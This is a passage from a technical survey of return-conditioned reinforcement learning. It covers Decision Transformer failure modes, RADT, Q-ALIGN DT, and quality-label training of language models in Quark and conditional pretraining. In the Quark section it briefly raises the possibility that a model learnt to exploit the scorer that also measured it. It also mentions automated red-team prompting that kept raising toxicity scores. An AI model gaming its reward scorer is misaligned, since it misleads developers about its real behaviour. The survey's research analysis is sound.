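- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one standard result, meaning a particular reward and next state, and the chance of any other result is at most ε.
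- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received after each step.

Under these assumptions,

target return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero and so is the bound, so the policy earns at least the target on average. If the target is also the best possible return from each starting state, the policy is optimal. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the environment becomes more random. For example, with ten steps and a target that 10 per cent of the records reached, the average return falls short by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if actions have an unusual result once in a thousand times. If they have one once in a hundred times, the bound is 12 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

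A bound can be pessimistic, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct cases in which a small amount of chance does lower the return by this much. In one, a safe action always returns 0.99, while a gamble returns 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise 0. The safe action never returns exactly 1, so a policy asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. In this case, asking for 0.99 instead would make the policy choose the safe action.

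In another case, no target return produces a good policy. A good action returns 1 with a probability of 99 per cent, and a bad action returns 1 with a probability of 1 per cent, but the recorded agent took the good action only 1 per cent of the time and the bad one otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a return of 1 is equally likely to have come from either action (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01), so a policy asked for 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, when it could average 0.99. The only other return on record is 0, and asking for that gives a worse average.

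Coverage can fail even when nothing in the environment is random. In another example, one opening action leads to a rich place, where each step can earn 1 point, and the other to a poor place, where each step can earn half a point. The recorded agents took the earning action only 10 per cent of the time in the rich place, compared with 50 per cent in the poor one. Earning 3 points took a run of three such steps in the rich place, a 1-in-1,000 chance, or six in the poor place, a 1-in-64 chance. A policy asked for 3 points therefore usually goes to the poor place. Only the rich place can yield a return above half the number of steps, and with 20 steps, fewer than one attempt in ten billion earns that much.

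The same problem appeared with real networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks on a plane with a goal region that gave a reward of +1 per step, surrounded by a ring that gave −1 per step. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive return, and none of the return-conditioned policies learnt to achieve one. With a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal, the same methods did well on the same walks. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related failure. The achieved return can follow the target up to about the best return in the data, then drop sharply when the target goes higher.

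Consistency is the easiest condition to meet because the Decision Transformer's program already subtracts each reward from the target. Methods that choose a new target at every step, such as exponential tilt, do not meet it.

### Training again on the agent's own attempts

The practice loop of upside-down reinforcement learning does not always solve this problem. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove that the loop does not reach the best policy in general, and can make a perfect policy worse. It would work in the gambling environment for a target of 1, since each round under that target halves the odds of a₁ relative to a₂.

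Their example has two outcomes, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. Each action produces the outcome of the same name 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent of the time. The user requests each outcome equally often. The best policy always takes the action that matches the request and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose the agent starts with this policy, using each action in half its attempts. Of the attempts that ended in outcome 1, 60 per cent used action 1, and the other 40 per cent used action 0 and reached that outcome by chance. Supervised learning copies these proportions, so the new policy takes the right action only 60 per cent of the time and succeeds 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Further rounds don't change these percentages, however many attempts the agent makes.

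As in Eysenbach and colleagues' example, the loss comes from pooling attempts at different goals. Štrupl and colleagues' proof applies whenever the best action on the last step differs between two goals and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. If the actions were fully reliable, an attempt that ended in outcome 1 could only have used action 1, and the loop would find the best policy.

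Štrupl and colleagues analyse a simplified loop that, unlike practical versions, does not learn more often from the best episodes. They acknowledge that practical versions have produced useful policies in environments that involve chance, but do not determine when this happens.

### Two mediocre attempts that do not combine

Removing chance doesn't remove every difficulty. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a two-step example in which action a₁ always earns 0 and action a₂ always earns 1. The best plan is to take a₂ twice and earn 2. The data contain two attempts:

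| | First action | Reward | Second action | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | a₁ | 0 | a₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Attempt B | a₂ | 1 | a₁ | 0 | 1 |

The records include both actions at both steps, so a method that evaluates each step separately can identify a₂ as the better action each time. It would join the first half of attempt B to the second half of attempt A. A return-conditioned policy has two examples of the opening move, one with each action. Both are labelled 1, and no example is labelled 2.

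A network's behaviour when told to reach 2 depends on how it generalises. Zhou and colleagues assume that it treats an unfamiliar situation as a mixture of recorded situations that end in the same state. Under this assumption, the network opens with a₁ half the time, after which it can no longer reach 2.

A critic could reject that assumption, since a network might extrapolate from the label 1 to the label 2 in some better way. A second argument in the same paper closes this gap for policies that see only the current state and target. Consider two environments, each with two steps and the actions "left" and "right". In the first, right earns 1 on step one and left earns 1 on step two. The data contain the attempts left-left and right-right. In the second environment, left always earns 1, and the data contain left-right and right-left. Once the rewards have been added up into returns-to-go,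 both datasets become the same four training examples:

| Step | Return-to-go | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | left |
| 2 | 0 | right |

The best opening move is to the right in the first environment and to the left in the second. Nothing in these examples distinguishes the two environments, so any training method produces a policy that loses at least half a point on average in one of them. The individual rewards would distinguish the environments, but those rewards can't be recovered from the return-to-go.

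Real networks sometimes join parts of different attempts anyway, as the Decision Transformer did in the shortest-path task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this ability with a point moving around a wall, where some recorded attempts covered the first half of the route and others the second. A small network without memory almost matched the conventional methods, because it copied the usual behaviour until it reached a place where the return label indicated which way to go. The Decision Transformer failed because it received the whole history, and no recorded attempt with that history went on to reach the goal. When the researchers added attempts that started in the wrong direction, the small network failed too.

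Zhou and colleagues propose generating the missing attempts. Their method trains two models on the records, one that predicts the next state and reward after an action and one that imitates the recorded agents. The imitator then acts in the environment simulated by the first model, beginning from recorded starting states. The method keeps only the simulated attempts whose predicted return beats the best return in the data, and trains a conditioned policy on them. In the two-step example, the imitator would take a₂ twice in about a quarter of its simulated attempts, and these would pass the filter with a return of 2.

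They tested this in a maze where half the recorded attempts took a long detour to the goal and the other half covered only the start of the short route. The new method averaged a return of 91.5, above the best recorded return of 71.8, while the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and CQL 34.8. In three robot-arm tasks, each recorded attempt performed only one of two phases. The new method completed both phases in 48 to 68 per cent of its attempts, CQL in 11 to 34 per cent, and the Decision Transformer in none. The imitator alone succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts on the easiest task and 7 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest task, replacing either model with a simpler network reduced success to zero.

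In an environment with chance, the filter would favour lucky simulated runs, and Zhou and colleagues name such environments as an open problem. They also defend conditioning when the data are good. In a family of deterministic tasks where three-quarters of the records were optimal, a conditioned network with 16 hidden units performed perfectly at every task size. Q-learning, which predicts the return of each action, did no better than a fixed choice of action, even with networks that grew with the task. Its network has to represent intermediate estimates that can be far more complicated than the best policy.

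### Where luck enters when the output is text

None of these experiments involves a language model, so applying them to text is mostly inference. A single reply scored by a fixed scorer seems to be a favourable case, because the same words always get the same score, which makes ε zero in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. The theorem allows prompts to vary and the model to sample its words at random, since that randomness belongs to the policy. Coverage is the harder condition to meet, because the data must contain replies with the target score for every kind of prompt. If no recorded reply to a hard question scored 10, the theorem does not cover asking for a 10 there.

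A noisy grader reintroduces luck, because some essays get high scores by chance. Suppose half the essays in a dataset are solid and half are eccentric. Graders give a solid essay an 8 on 95 per cent of occasions and a 10 on the rest, for an average of 8.1. They give an eccentric essay a 10 on 30 per cent of occasions and a 2 on the rest, for an average of 4.4. Of the essays labelled 10, 86 per cent are eccentric (0.30 ÷ 0.35). A model conditioned on "10" copies that mix, and its essays average 4.9. Graders rate eccentric essays far lower on average, and those essays get most of the 10s only because their grades vary more.

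Noise that affected all essays equally would do less harm. Some essays worth an 8 would get a 10, so the model's work would fall short of the target, but better essays would still get a 10 more often than worse ones.

Averaging several independent grades for each essay before training would play the same role as the cluster averages in ESPER. A reward model that gives every text one fixed score also removes this kind of luck, though any systematic errors in its scores remain.

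Conversation is harder, and Paster and colleagues name it as an example of a task that involves chance. Suppose a customer-service model trains on whole conversations labelled with the customer's final rating. A curt answer can earn a 10 from an easy-going customer, so a model asked for a 10 partly imitates replies that worked only because of who received them. The developer can't replay the same conversation with twenty other customers and average the ratings. The developer could instead group conversations by how the model behaved, as ESPER does, but that requires a second model that can predict what customers will say next.

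## When the policy ignores the return it is given

A Decision Transformer may also fail by behaving much the same whatever target return it receives. Chen and colleagues had found a near-perfect match between target and achieved returns on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but two later groups tested more datasets and often found that the target had much less effect.

### How closely the achieved return follows the target

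In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) spaced seven targets evenly between the bottom 5 per cent and the top 5 per cent of the returns in each dataset. They trained each method three times, ran 100 episodes for every target, and averaged the absolute difference between the target and the achieved return. They scaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. On this scale, a policy that always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6, the lowest possible for any constant score.

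The experiments used four simulated robots and three kinds of D4RL data. Medium data come from a single mediocre policy, medium-replay data from the training history of an agent up to that level, and medium-expert data half from a mediocre policy and half from an expert. On the medium data for HalfCheetah and for Ant, a four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer's error was about 37, worse than ignoring the target and always aiming for the middle. On Ant's medium-replay data, which cover a wide range of returns, the error was still 23.2.

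Tanaka and colleagues also tracked the return-to-go during these Ant episodes. It should end near zero, but it fell in an almost straight line and finished far below zero for every target. The robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had earned the requested amount.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) used a finer sweep, raising the target in steps of 100 points across a fixed range for each robot (−280 to 12,135 for HalfCheetah) and running 30 episodes per target. Yang and Zhang report that the achieved return on HalfCheetah hardly changed with the target. They measured error as the root mean square difference between the target and the achieved return, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On the medium data, the Decision Transformer's error was 29.2. A policy that always scored 42.6, the Decision Transformer's best published score on that data, would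 have an error of 29.8.

That comparison is harsher than it looks. The medium policy performs at about a third of the expert's level (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Decision ConvFormer*), so more than half of the targets are returns that the data don't contain. Even a policy that hit every target up to 42.6 and stayed at 42.6 for the rest would have an error of 25.1. On the medium-replay data, where Tanaka and colleagues kept the targets within the recorded range, the Decision Transformer's error was only 7.2, so it did respond to the target there.

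The medium-expert data give a cleaner test because they include expert runs. The Decision Transformer's error on HalfCheetah was 19.8. A policy that could run at only two speeds, scoring 42 or 92 points, would have an error of about 19 if it always picked the one closer to the target. The result is consistent with the two-level response that Emmons and colleagues saw on Walker.

### Looking for the return inside the network

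Tanaka and colleagues blame the transformer's attention mechanism. The network represents each return, state and action as a token, and updates each token with a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The weights, called attention scores, sum to one, so weight given to states is not available for returns. In the first layer of the Ant model, most of the weight went to states and very little to returns.

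Attention scores are an imperfect guide to influence, because a token with a small weight can still change the output if its content is large. Removing the input is a more direct test. Kim and colleagues replaced all the returns with zeros while a trained model controlled Hopper. The Decision Transformer's score fell only slightly, while the score of their own model, which replaces attention with a fixed filter over the current and previous steps, fell by more than 40 per cent. The experiment measured performance, not return alignment, but it indicates that the Decision Transformer had made little use of the returns.

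### Why training permits this

A network that ignores the return pays for it in training only if the return would have improved its prediction of the next action. With unlimited data, the largest possible improvement is

I(a; g | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, g),

where H is the average uncertainty about the action a, measured in bits, s is everything else in the input, and g is the return-to-go. This quantity is called conditional mutual information. It can be close to zero even when the return and the action are strongly related, because s may already contain the same information.

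Suppose half the recorded episodes come from a jogger with a return of 20 and half from a sprinter with a return of 80. The sprinter takes a long stride on 90 per cent of steps and the jogger on 10 per cent. The robot's current speed identifies the runner correctly 99 per cent of the time. The lowest possible loss depends on what the network uses:

| Inputs used | Loss per step, in bits |
|---|---|
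| Neither speed nor return | 1.000 |
| Return only | 0.469 |
| Speed only | 0.494 |
| Speed and return | 0.469 |

Without the speed, the return saves 0.531 bits per step. Once the network uses the speed, the return saves only 0.025.

The return still matters on the 1 per cent of steps where it conflicts with the speed. If the robot is moving fast but is given a return of 20, the right policy takes a long stride 10 per cent of the time, but a network that relies on speed takes one 89 per cent of the time. Users create this combination when they ask a fast robot to slow down. The mistake also sustains itself, because each long stride keeps the speed high, which leads the network to take another.

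An ideal network would still learn to use the return, even for a gain of only 0.025 bits. A real network has limited data and training time, and may never learn to use something that helps so little. If the data comes from one mediocre policy, ignoring the return may even be nearly correct. Episodes from a single policy differ in return partly because of chance events such as a stumble, and when chance causes the difference, the return carries little information about which action the policy chose.

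HalfCheetah fits this explanation well. Its reward at each step is the forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a network that receives the speed and the step number can estimate the return-to-go. But neither group measured how much information the return adds, so the explanation remains an inference. It is compatible with the attention-based explanation, since training is unlikely to give much weight to a token that hardly reduces the loss.

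Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that at most one return-to-go in the input can help the policy choose an action. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward received in between, so a sequence of 20 is equivalent to the latest one plus 19 rewards that the agent has already collected. Under the standard assumption that rewards reveal nothing about the environment beyond what the observations and actions do, those 19 rewards add nothing useful for the decision.

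### A separate pathway for the return

To fix this, Tanaka and colleagues' Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) removes the returns from the main sequence. Its self-attention runs over states and actions only, and the returns enter through two added components.

The first component lets each state or action token attend to the returns and nothing else. Writing xᵢ for a state or action token and rⱼ for a return token, it computes

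zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V rⱼ, with Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1,

where V is a learnt matrix and the sum covers the returns up to the current step. States can no longer take any of this weight. The component then adds the result to the token:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + (1 + λᵢ) ⊗ zᵢ.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplication component by component. The network calculates the scaling factor λᵢ from xᵢ and zᵢ. This factor starts at zero, so training begins with plain addition.

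The second component links each token to the return at the same time step. Two small networks convert that return into a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ, which the component applies after normalising the token:

xᵢ″ = (1 + γᵢ) ⊗ LayerNorm(xᵢ) + βᵢ.

The training loss is the same as before. RADT therefore makes the return easier to use without making it more valuable to use, and the network could still learn to ignore it by shrinking V, γ and β towards zero. In the experiments it usually did not. The figures below average the four robots, on the seven-target scale:

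| Data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

RADT reduced the error by about 45 per cent across all twelve datasets. It helped most on the medium-replay data, where the episodes vary most. On HalfCheetah's medium data it barely reduced the error, from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues point to the extremely lopsided distribution of returns in that dataset, and RADT's new pathway can't supply information that the data lack.

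The reported reduction is larger on four Atari games, at 65.5 per cent. Much of it comes from Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error was 184 and varied greatly between training runs. On the other three games, the average error fell by about half.

Removing one component at a time showed that the second accounted for most of the reduction in error on the robots. On Hopper's medium-replay data, RADT had 93 per cent of the Decision Transformer's error with only the first component, 59 per cent with only the second, and 36 per cent with both. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' argument, because the second component uses only the return from the same step. Their own model removes returns from the transformer entirely and applies the latest one as a scale and shift just before the model outputs the action. It scored higher than the Decision Transformer on the walking and running tasks.

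RADT's best scores also rose, though mainly on Hopper. Trained on Hopper's medium data and given a high target return, it scored 93.7, compared with a published 67.6 for the Decision Transformer. On HalfCheetah's medium data, RADT scored 42.8 and the Decision Transformer 42.6.

### A critic that keeps targets in order

Yang and Zhang changed the training loss instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a critic, which is a second network that estimates the return Q(s, a) to expect after taking action a in state s. The policy π should then satisfy

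∂Q(s, π(s, R)) / ∂R ≥ 0

while it learns to predict the recorded actions. Raising the target return R must never lead to an action that the critic values less.

Computing this derivative is slow, so the training program compares two targets instead. It draws a random number δ from a normal distribution centred on zero and adds it to every return in the input. The policy produces one action, â, for the original returns and another, â^δ, for the shifted ones. The alignment loss at each step is

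|Q(s, â^δ) − Q(s, â)| if the two values are in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a target of 60 produces an action that the critic values at 55, and a target of 70 produces one valued at 52. The alignment loss is 3. If the second value were 56 or 90, the loss would be zero. The program treats the original value as fixed, so the loss corrects only the action for the shifted target. The total loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus a weight times the alignment loss.

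The alignment loss doesn't require the achieved return to equal the target. A policy that gave the same action for every target would have an alignment loss of zero. The prediction loss has to tie particular targets to particular levels of performance, and the alignment loss corrects reversals in their order. Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the policy for widening gaps that were already in the right order, but training became unstable and the score on Walker's medium data fell from 95.1 to 14.3.

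The random shifts have a standard deviation of 10,000 or 15,000 points for the walking and running robots, although Hopper's whole range is only about 3,250. On HalfCheetah's medium data, reducing the standard deviation to 500 points removed the benefit, and the best score fell from about 65 to 43. Large shifts pair each recorded state with targets it never had in the data, and the critic evaluates the result. In the running example, this gives the policy many more practice steps at high speed with a low target, which are the steps where the return matters.

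The critic needs its own adjustment. Its training target at each step is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′, R + Δ)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount of 0.99 on later rewards, and Δ is a fixed positive addition to the target. In practice, the program takes the lower of two critics' estimates. The critic therefore learns the value of continuing with a policy that aims higher than the recorded one. Without this addition it would mostly learn what mediocre continuations are worth, and would have little basis for ranking the better actions.

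The next table compares Q-ALIGN DT with RADT, Kim and colleagues' model, and QT and QCS, two methods that push the policy directly towards actions with high estimated value. The first three columns show the alignment error from the fine sweep over five training runs. The last column shows the average best score over the nine walking and running datasets. Most of these scores come from each method's original paper.

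| Method | Error, all nine datasets | Error, HalfCheetah medium | Error, HalfCheetah medium-expert | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 29.2 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.9 | 28.9 | 17.9 | 82.2 |
| RADT | 18.6 | 25.2 | 17.6 | incomplete |
| QT | 34.2 | 28.1 | 21.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 28.9 | 44.0 | 90.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 95.2 |

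The most convincing figure is the 1.2 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, because it covers targets between the two levels at which the recorded policies ran. The improvement on the medium data is partly due to better running. Q-ALIGN DT's best score there was 65.3, and a policy that can reach more of the targets has a lower error even if it is no better at matching the reachable ones.

RADT still had the lowest error on two of the three Hopper datasets. But on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data its error was 50.2, as bad as that of a policy that always scored 9. Tanaka and colleagues had measured an error of 1.8 on the same data with targets inside the recorded range. RADT's error probably rises sharply when the target is far beyond that range.

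Part of Q-ALIGN DT's improvement comes from a small filter that Yang and Zhang added to the transformer's attention layers. The filter alone reduced the Decision Transformer's average error from 21.4 to 19.3. The alignment loss alone reduced it to 12.8, and the two together reduced it to 9.1.

In a separate test, Yang and Zhang took policies trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and tried to make the robot hold speeds between 0 and 3 by changing only the target return. At each of 200 steps, the score drops by the difference between the actual and requested speed. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142, while the Decision Transformer and RADT averaged −765 and −755. They call this zero-shot transfer, but it involved calibration. They tried 40 targets each for the slowest and fastest speeds, then interpolated between the best target for each. With only five trials for each speed, Q-ALIGN DT scored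 −159.

### Why aiming for the highest value removes the middle

QT and QCS achieve high best scores but control the return worse than the plain Decision Transformer. QT's loss explains why:

‖π(s, R) − a‖² − η Q(s, π(s, R)).

The first term pulls the policy towards the recorded action a, which depends on the return. The second term, weighted by η, rewards high estimated value equally at every target return, so it favours high-value actions even when the user has asked for a mediocre return.

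Suppose the action is a speed, the critic's estimate is −(speed − 10)², and the records contain a speed of 3 for a low return and 9 for a high one. With η at 4, the loss is lowest at speeds of 8.6 for the low return and 9.8 for the high one. The gap between the two speeds shrinks from 6 to 1.2, and it keeps shrinking as η grows. The alignment loss would not change the original speeds because they are already in the right order.

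On Walker's medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7. A policy that always scored 112.6, QT's best score there, would have an error of 68.9, so QT was scoring near its best whatever target it was given.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a critic without this side effect in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*. Their policy proposes actions for several targets near the requested one, and the program takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. They prove a limit on the error at each decision, which depends on how close the candidates' values come to the target and how accurate the critic is. The method needs a critic whose values have the right magnitudes, whereas the alignment loss mainly needs them to be in the right order.

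### What the theorems assume about the critic

Yang and Zhang's first theorem assumes finite numbers of states, actions and targets, and a critic that ranks the actions in every state. Requiring higher targets to map to equal or higher-ranked actions rules out most possible policies, which tightens the part of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound that comes from limited data. That part depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies. With 100 targets and 100 actions, the logarithm falls from 460 to 135 per state, so that part of the bound falls by only about a quarter. A wrong ranking could also exclude the policy that fits the data best, which would increase another term in the bound.

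The second theorem covers targets above every return in the data. If the critic is fixed and the dataset contains every action in every state, a policy given such a target will choose the action with the highest value estimated by the critic. This holds even when the critic is inaccurate, so if it gives a bad action the highest estimate, the policy will choose that action.

A third theorem shows that the critic itself converges to the best values achievable with recorded actions. The theorem assumes exact updates and a Δ large enough to lift every target above all recorded returns. In practice, Yang and Zhang limit Δ because a large Δ can make training unstable.

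In their experiments, a poor critic made the results worse. When they trained the critic once on the recorded data and then froze it, the average error on the medium data rose from 9.2 to 28.0, almost the error of a policy that scores 50 whatever the target. Most of the increase came at low targets, where the robot fell over in its first few steps and earned nearly nothing. The average best score on the same data fell from 87.7 to 79.7.

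Random noise did much less harm. Even the strongest noise Yang and Zhang added to the critic's estimates lowered the best score on Walker's medium data only from 95.1 to 90.7. They conclude that the method tolerates an inaccurate critic because it uses the order of the values, not their size. But random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, while a critic that consistently overrates one kind of action would keep pushing the policy toward it. The noise test also reports only best scores, which show little about how well the policy follows lower targets.

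AntMaze is a more realistic case of a weak critic, because the robot receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. The rank correlation between the critic's estimates and the actual returns was 0.94 on Hopper's medium data, but 0.36 on the simplest maze and 0.26 on a version with varied starts and goals. Q-ALIGN DT still scored 96.4 on the simplest maze, the best of the methods compared. On the varied version it scored 73.2, below CQL (84.0) and QT (83.7).

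## Language models trained with quality labels on text: Quark and conditional pretraining

With language models, the score is attached to a piece of text instead of an episode. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an already trained model on its own labelled samples. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the labels during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Both groups used automatic scorers instead of human graders.

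### The Quark loop

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, starts from a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a reward function that scores each continuation.

1. The model writes a continuation for every prompt. The program scores each one and stores it in a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own token, from r₁ for the worst to r_K for the best.
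3. The model trains on samples from all the quantiles, with the matching token in its input.
4. The model writes new continuations under r_K. These join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

The third step maximises the average of

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎, r_k) ),

where x is the prompt, y is the continuation, y₍<t₎ is the part of it before position t, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The first term is ordinary prediction with a label, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the original model, applied at each token. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05.

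The token records a text's rank within the pool, not a fixed score. A text in the top fifth can drop to a lower fifth when better texts arrive, and the program then relabels it. Upside-down reinforcement learning also trains an agent on its own attempts, but it discards the weaker ones, whereas Quark keeps them under lower labels.

A simplified calculation shows the effect of repetition. Suppose there are five quantiles, the model learns each one perfectly, no penalty applies, and each round adds as many texts as the first. The top token initially stands for the best 20 per cent of the original model's output. After one round of sampling under that token, 60 per cent of the pool comes from that best 20 per cent, so the top fifth of the pool corresponds to the best 6.7 per cent of the original output. After another round, it corresponds to the best 2.9 per cent.

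### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

Lu and colleagues first tried to make GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, less toxic. Google's Perspective service scored the text, and the program sorted it into five quantiles by score. Each model was tested by writing 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The main comparison was with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used on language models. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

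| Method | Average of the highest toxicity score per prompt | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts, the best earlier method | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, so these figures alone can't rule out that the model learnt to exploit the scorer. Human raters, the second measure, clearly preferred Quark's text to GPT-2's, but the comparison with PPO was closer. On prompts like those used in training, raters judged Quark's text less toxic in 12 per cent of pairs and PPO's in another 12 per cent. On unfamiliar story prompts, they judged Quark's less toxic in 15 per cent of pairs and PPO's in 8 per cent.

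In the sentiment experiments, the models had to write continuations that went against the mood of the prompt. After negative prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 0 per cent of the time, PPO 43 per cent and Quark 47 per cent. After neutral prompts, Quark raised the positive share from 50 to 95 per cent. When the goal was negative text, Quark lowered the positive share after positive prompts from 99 to 27.5 per cent.

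Repetition was harder for Quark to reduce. With a smaller GPT-2, eight quantiles and a reward for varied wording, Quark cut the share of repeated word pairs from 69 to 40 per cent. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated words, cut it to 24 per cent. Combining the two methods cut it to 19 per cent and raised human ratings of overall quality to 3.87, from 3.00 with unlikelihood training alone.

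### What the repeated sampling contributes

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of the loop mattered by changing the source of the new samples and the quantiles used in training. Variety here means the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| New samples written under | Quantiles used in training | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
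| Top token | All | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Random token | All | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| None (original model) | All | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Top token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| None (model in training) | Best only | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

The simplified calculation shows why the second and third rows are almost equal. Sampling equally often under each token reproduces the mix already in the pool, as does sampling from the original model, so the boundary of the top fifth doesn't move in either case. Both versions therefore have roughly the same effect as conditioning once. A single round of conditioning accounts for about 70 per cent of Quark's reduction in toxicity from the original GPT-2's score of 0.527 on the test prompts, and the repeated rounds account for the rest.

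Using more quantiles lowered toxicity further and made the language slightly worse. The identity for conditioned models predicts this. With K quantiles, the top label covers 1/K of the pool, so asking for it can multiply the overall share of any text by at most K, and a larger K allows stronger selection. Sampling more often, with the same number of training steps, also lowered toxicity. Removing the drift penalty had a much smaller effect, changing toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and raising perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3.

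### A "good" or "bad" token before each sentence

Korbak and colleagues used only two labels but applied them from the start of training. Their program splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A scorer rates each segment, and the program inserts a "good" token before segments that score at or above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model then trains on the labelled text with the ordinary prediction loss. During generation, the program starts the text with the "good" token. For prose, it also sets the probability of both tokens to zero so the model can't switch to "bad" partway through.

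About 1 per cent of segments carried no label, which helped the model handle ordinary text. Labelling each segment worked much better than putting one label at the top of the document. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the approach as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the developer conditions a model of ordinary text on evidence about what people prefer.

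The researchers ran three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. For personal information and PEP 8, the threshold was zero, so a single detected violation made a segment "bad". For toxicity, the reported threshold of 0.00056 is probably the classifier's estimated probability that a sentence is toxic. If so, many sentences that few readers would find offensive must have carried the "bad" label.

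They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use the scores:

- **Conditional training** is the method just described.
- **Filtering** deletes every document whose average score is below a threshold and repeats the remaining documents until the model has trained on the same number of tokens.
- **Unlikelihood training** makes each token in a bad segment less probable by adding log(1 − p) to the objective, where p is the model's probability for that token.
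- **Reward-weighted regression** multiplies a segment's contribution to training by exp(R/β), so high-scoring segments count for more. Here β controls how strongly the score matters.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same with the difference between the score and the model's own prediction of it.

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model with the scorer that had produced the labels. To measure general ability, they estimated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. For the Python task, they used Codex, a related model that writes code, instead of GPT-3.

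Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Of the five objectives, it was the only one that no other beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly and still reduced ability considerably. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity sharply but led to poor accuracy on a reading test, where conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the model with ordinary pretraining solved more problems than the others, except that filtering closed the gap when the model had 100 attempts per problem.

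The researchers also had another model, InstructGPT, search for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models' scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times lower than those of ordinarily pretrained models. But all the models' scores were still rising after the tenth round, so the "good" label didn't make any of them safe against a persistent attacker.

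### Labels from the start, or ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuning

The usual procedure is to pretrain on unlabelled text and correct the model afterwards. Korbak and colleagues reproduced this by training models normally for 50 or 90 per cent of their training, then switching to one of the five objectives. Conditional training from the start scored better than any of these runs on all three tasks. For personal information, where lower is better, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. It took ten rounds of attack to bring the model trained with labels throughout to the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

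Even the short fine-tuning runs used a far larger share of the training budget than is normal, which strengthens the case for early labels. The case is weakened by the fact that a model first trained with the two tokens during fine-tuning performs worse for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. More importantly, the comparison left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method most developers used. Korbak and colleagues tried a version of it but excluded it because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that early labels beat late labels and other supervised corrections in a small model.

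### Labelling bad text or deleting it

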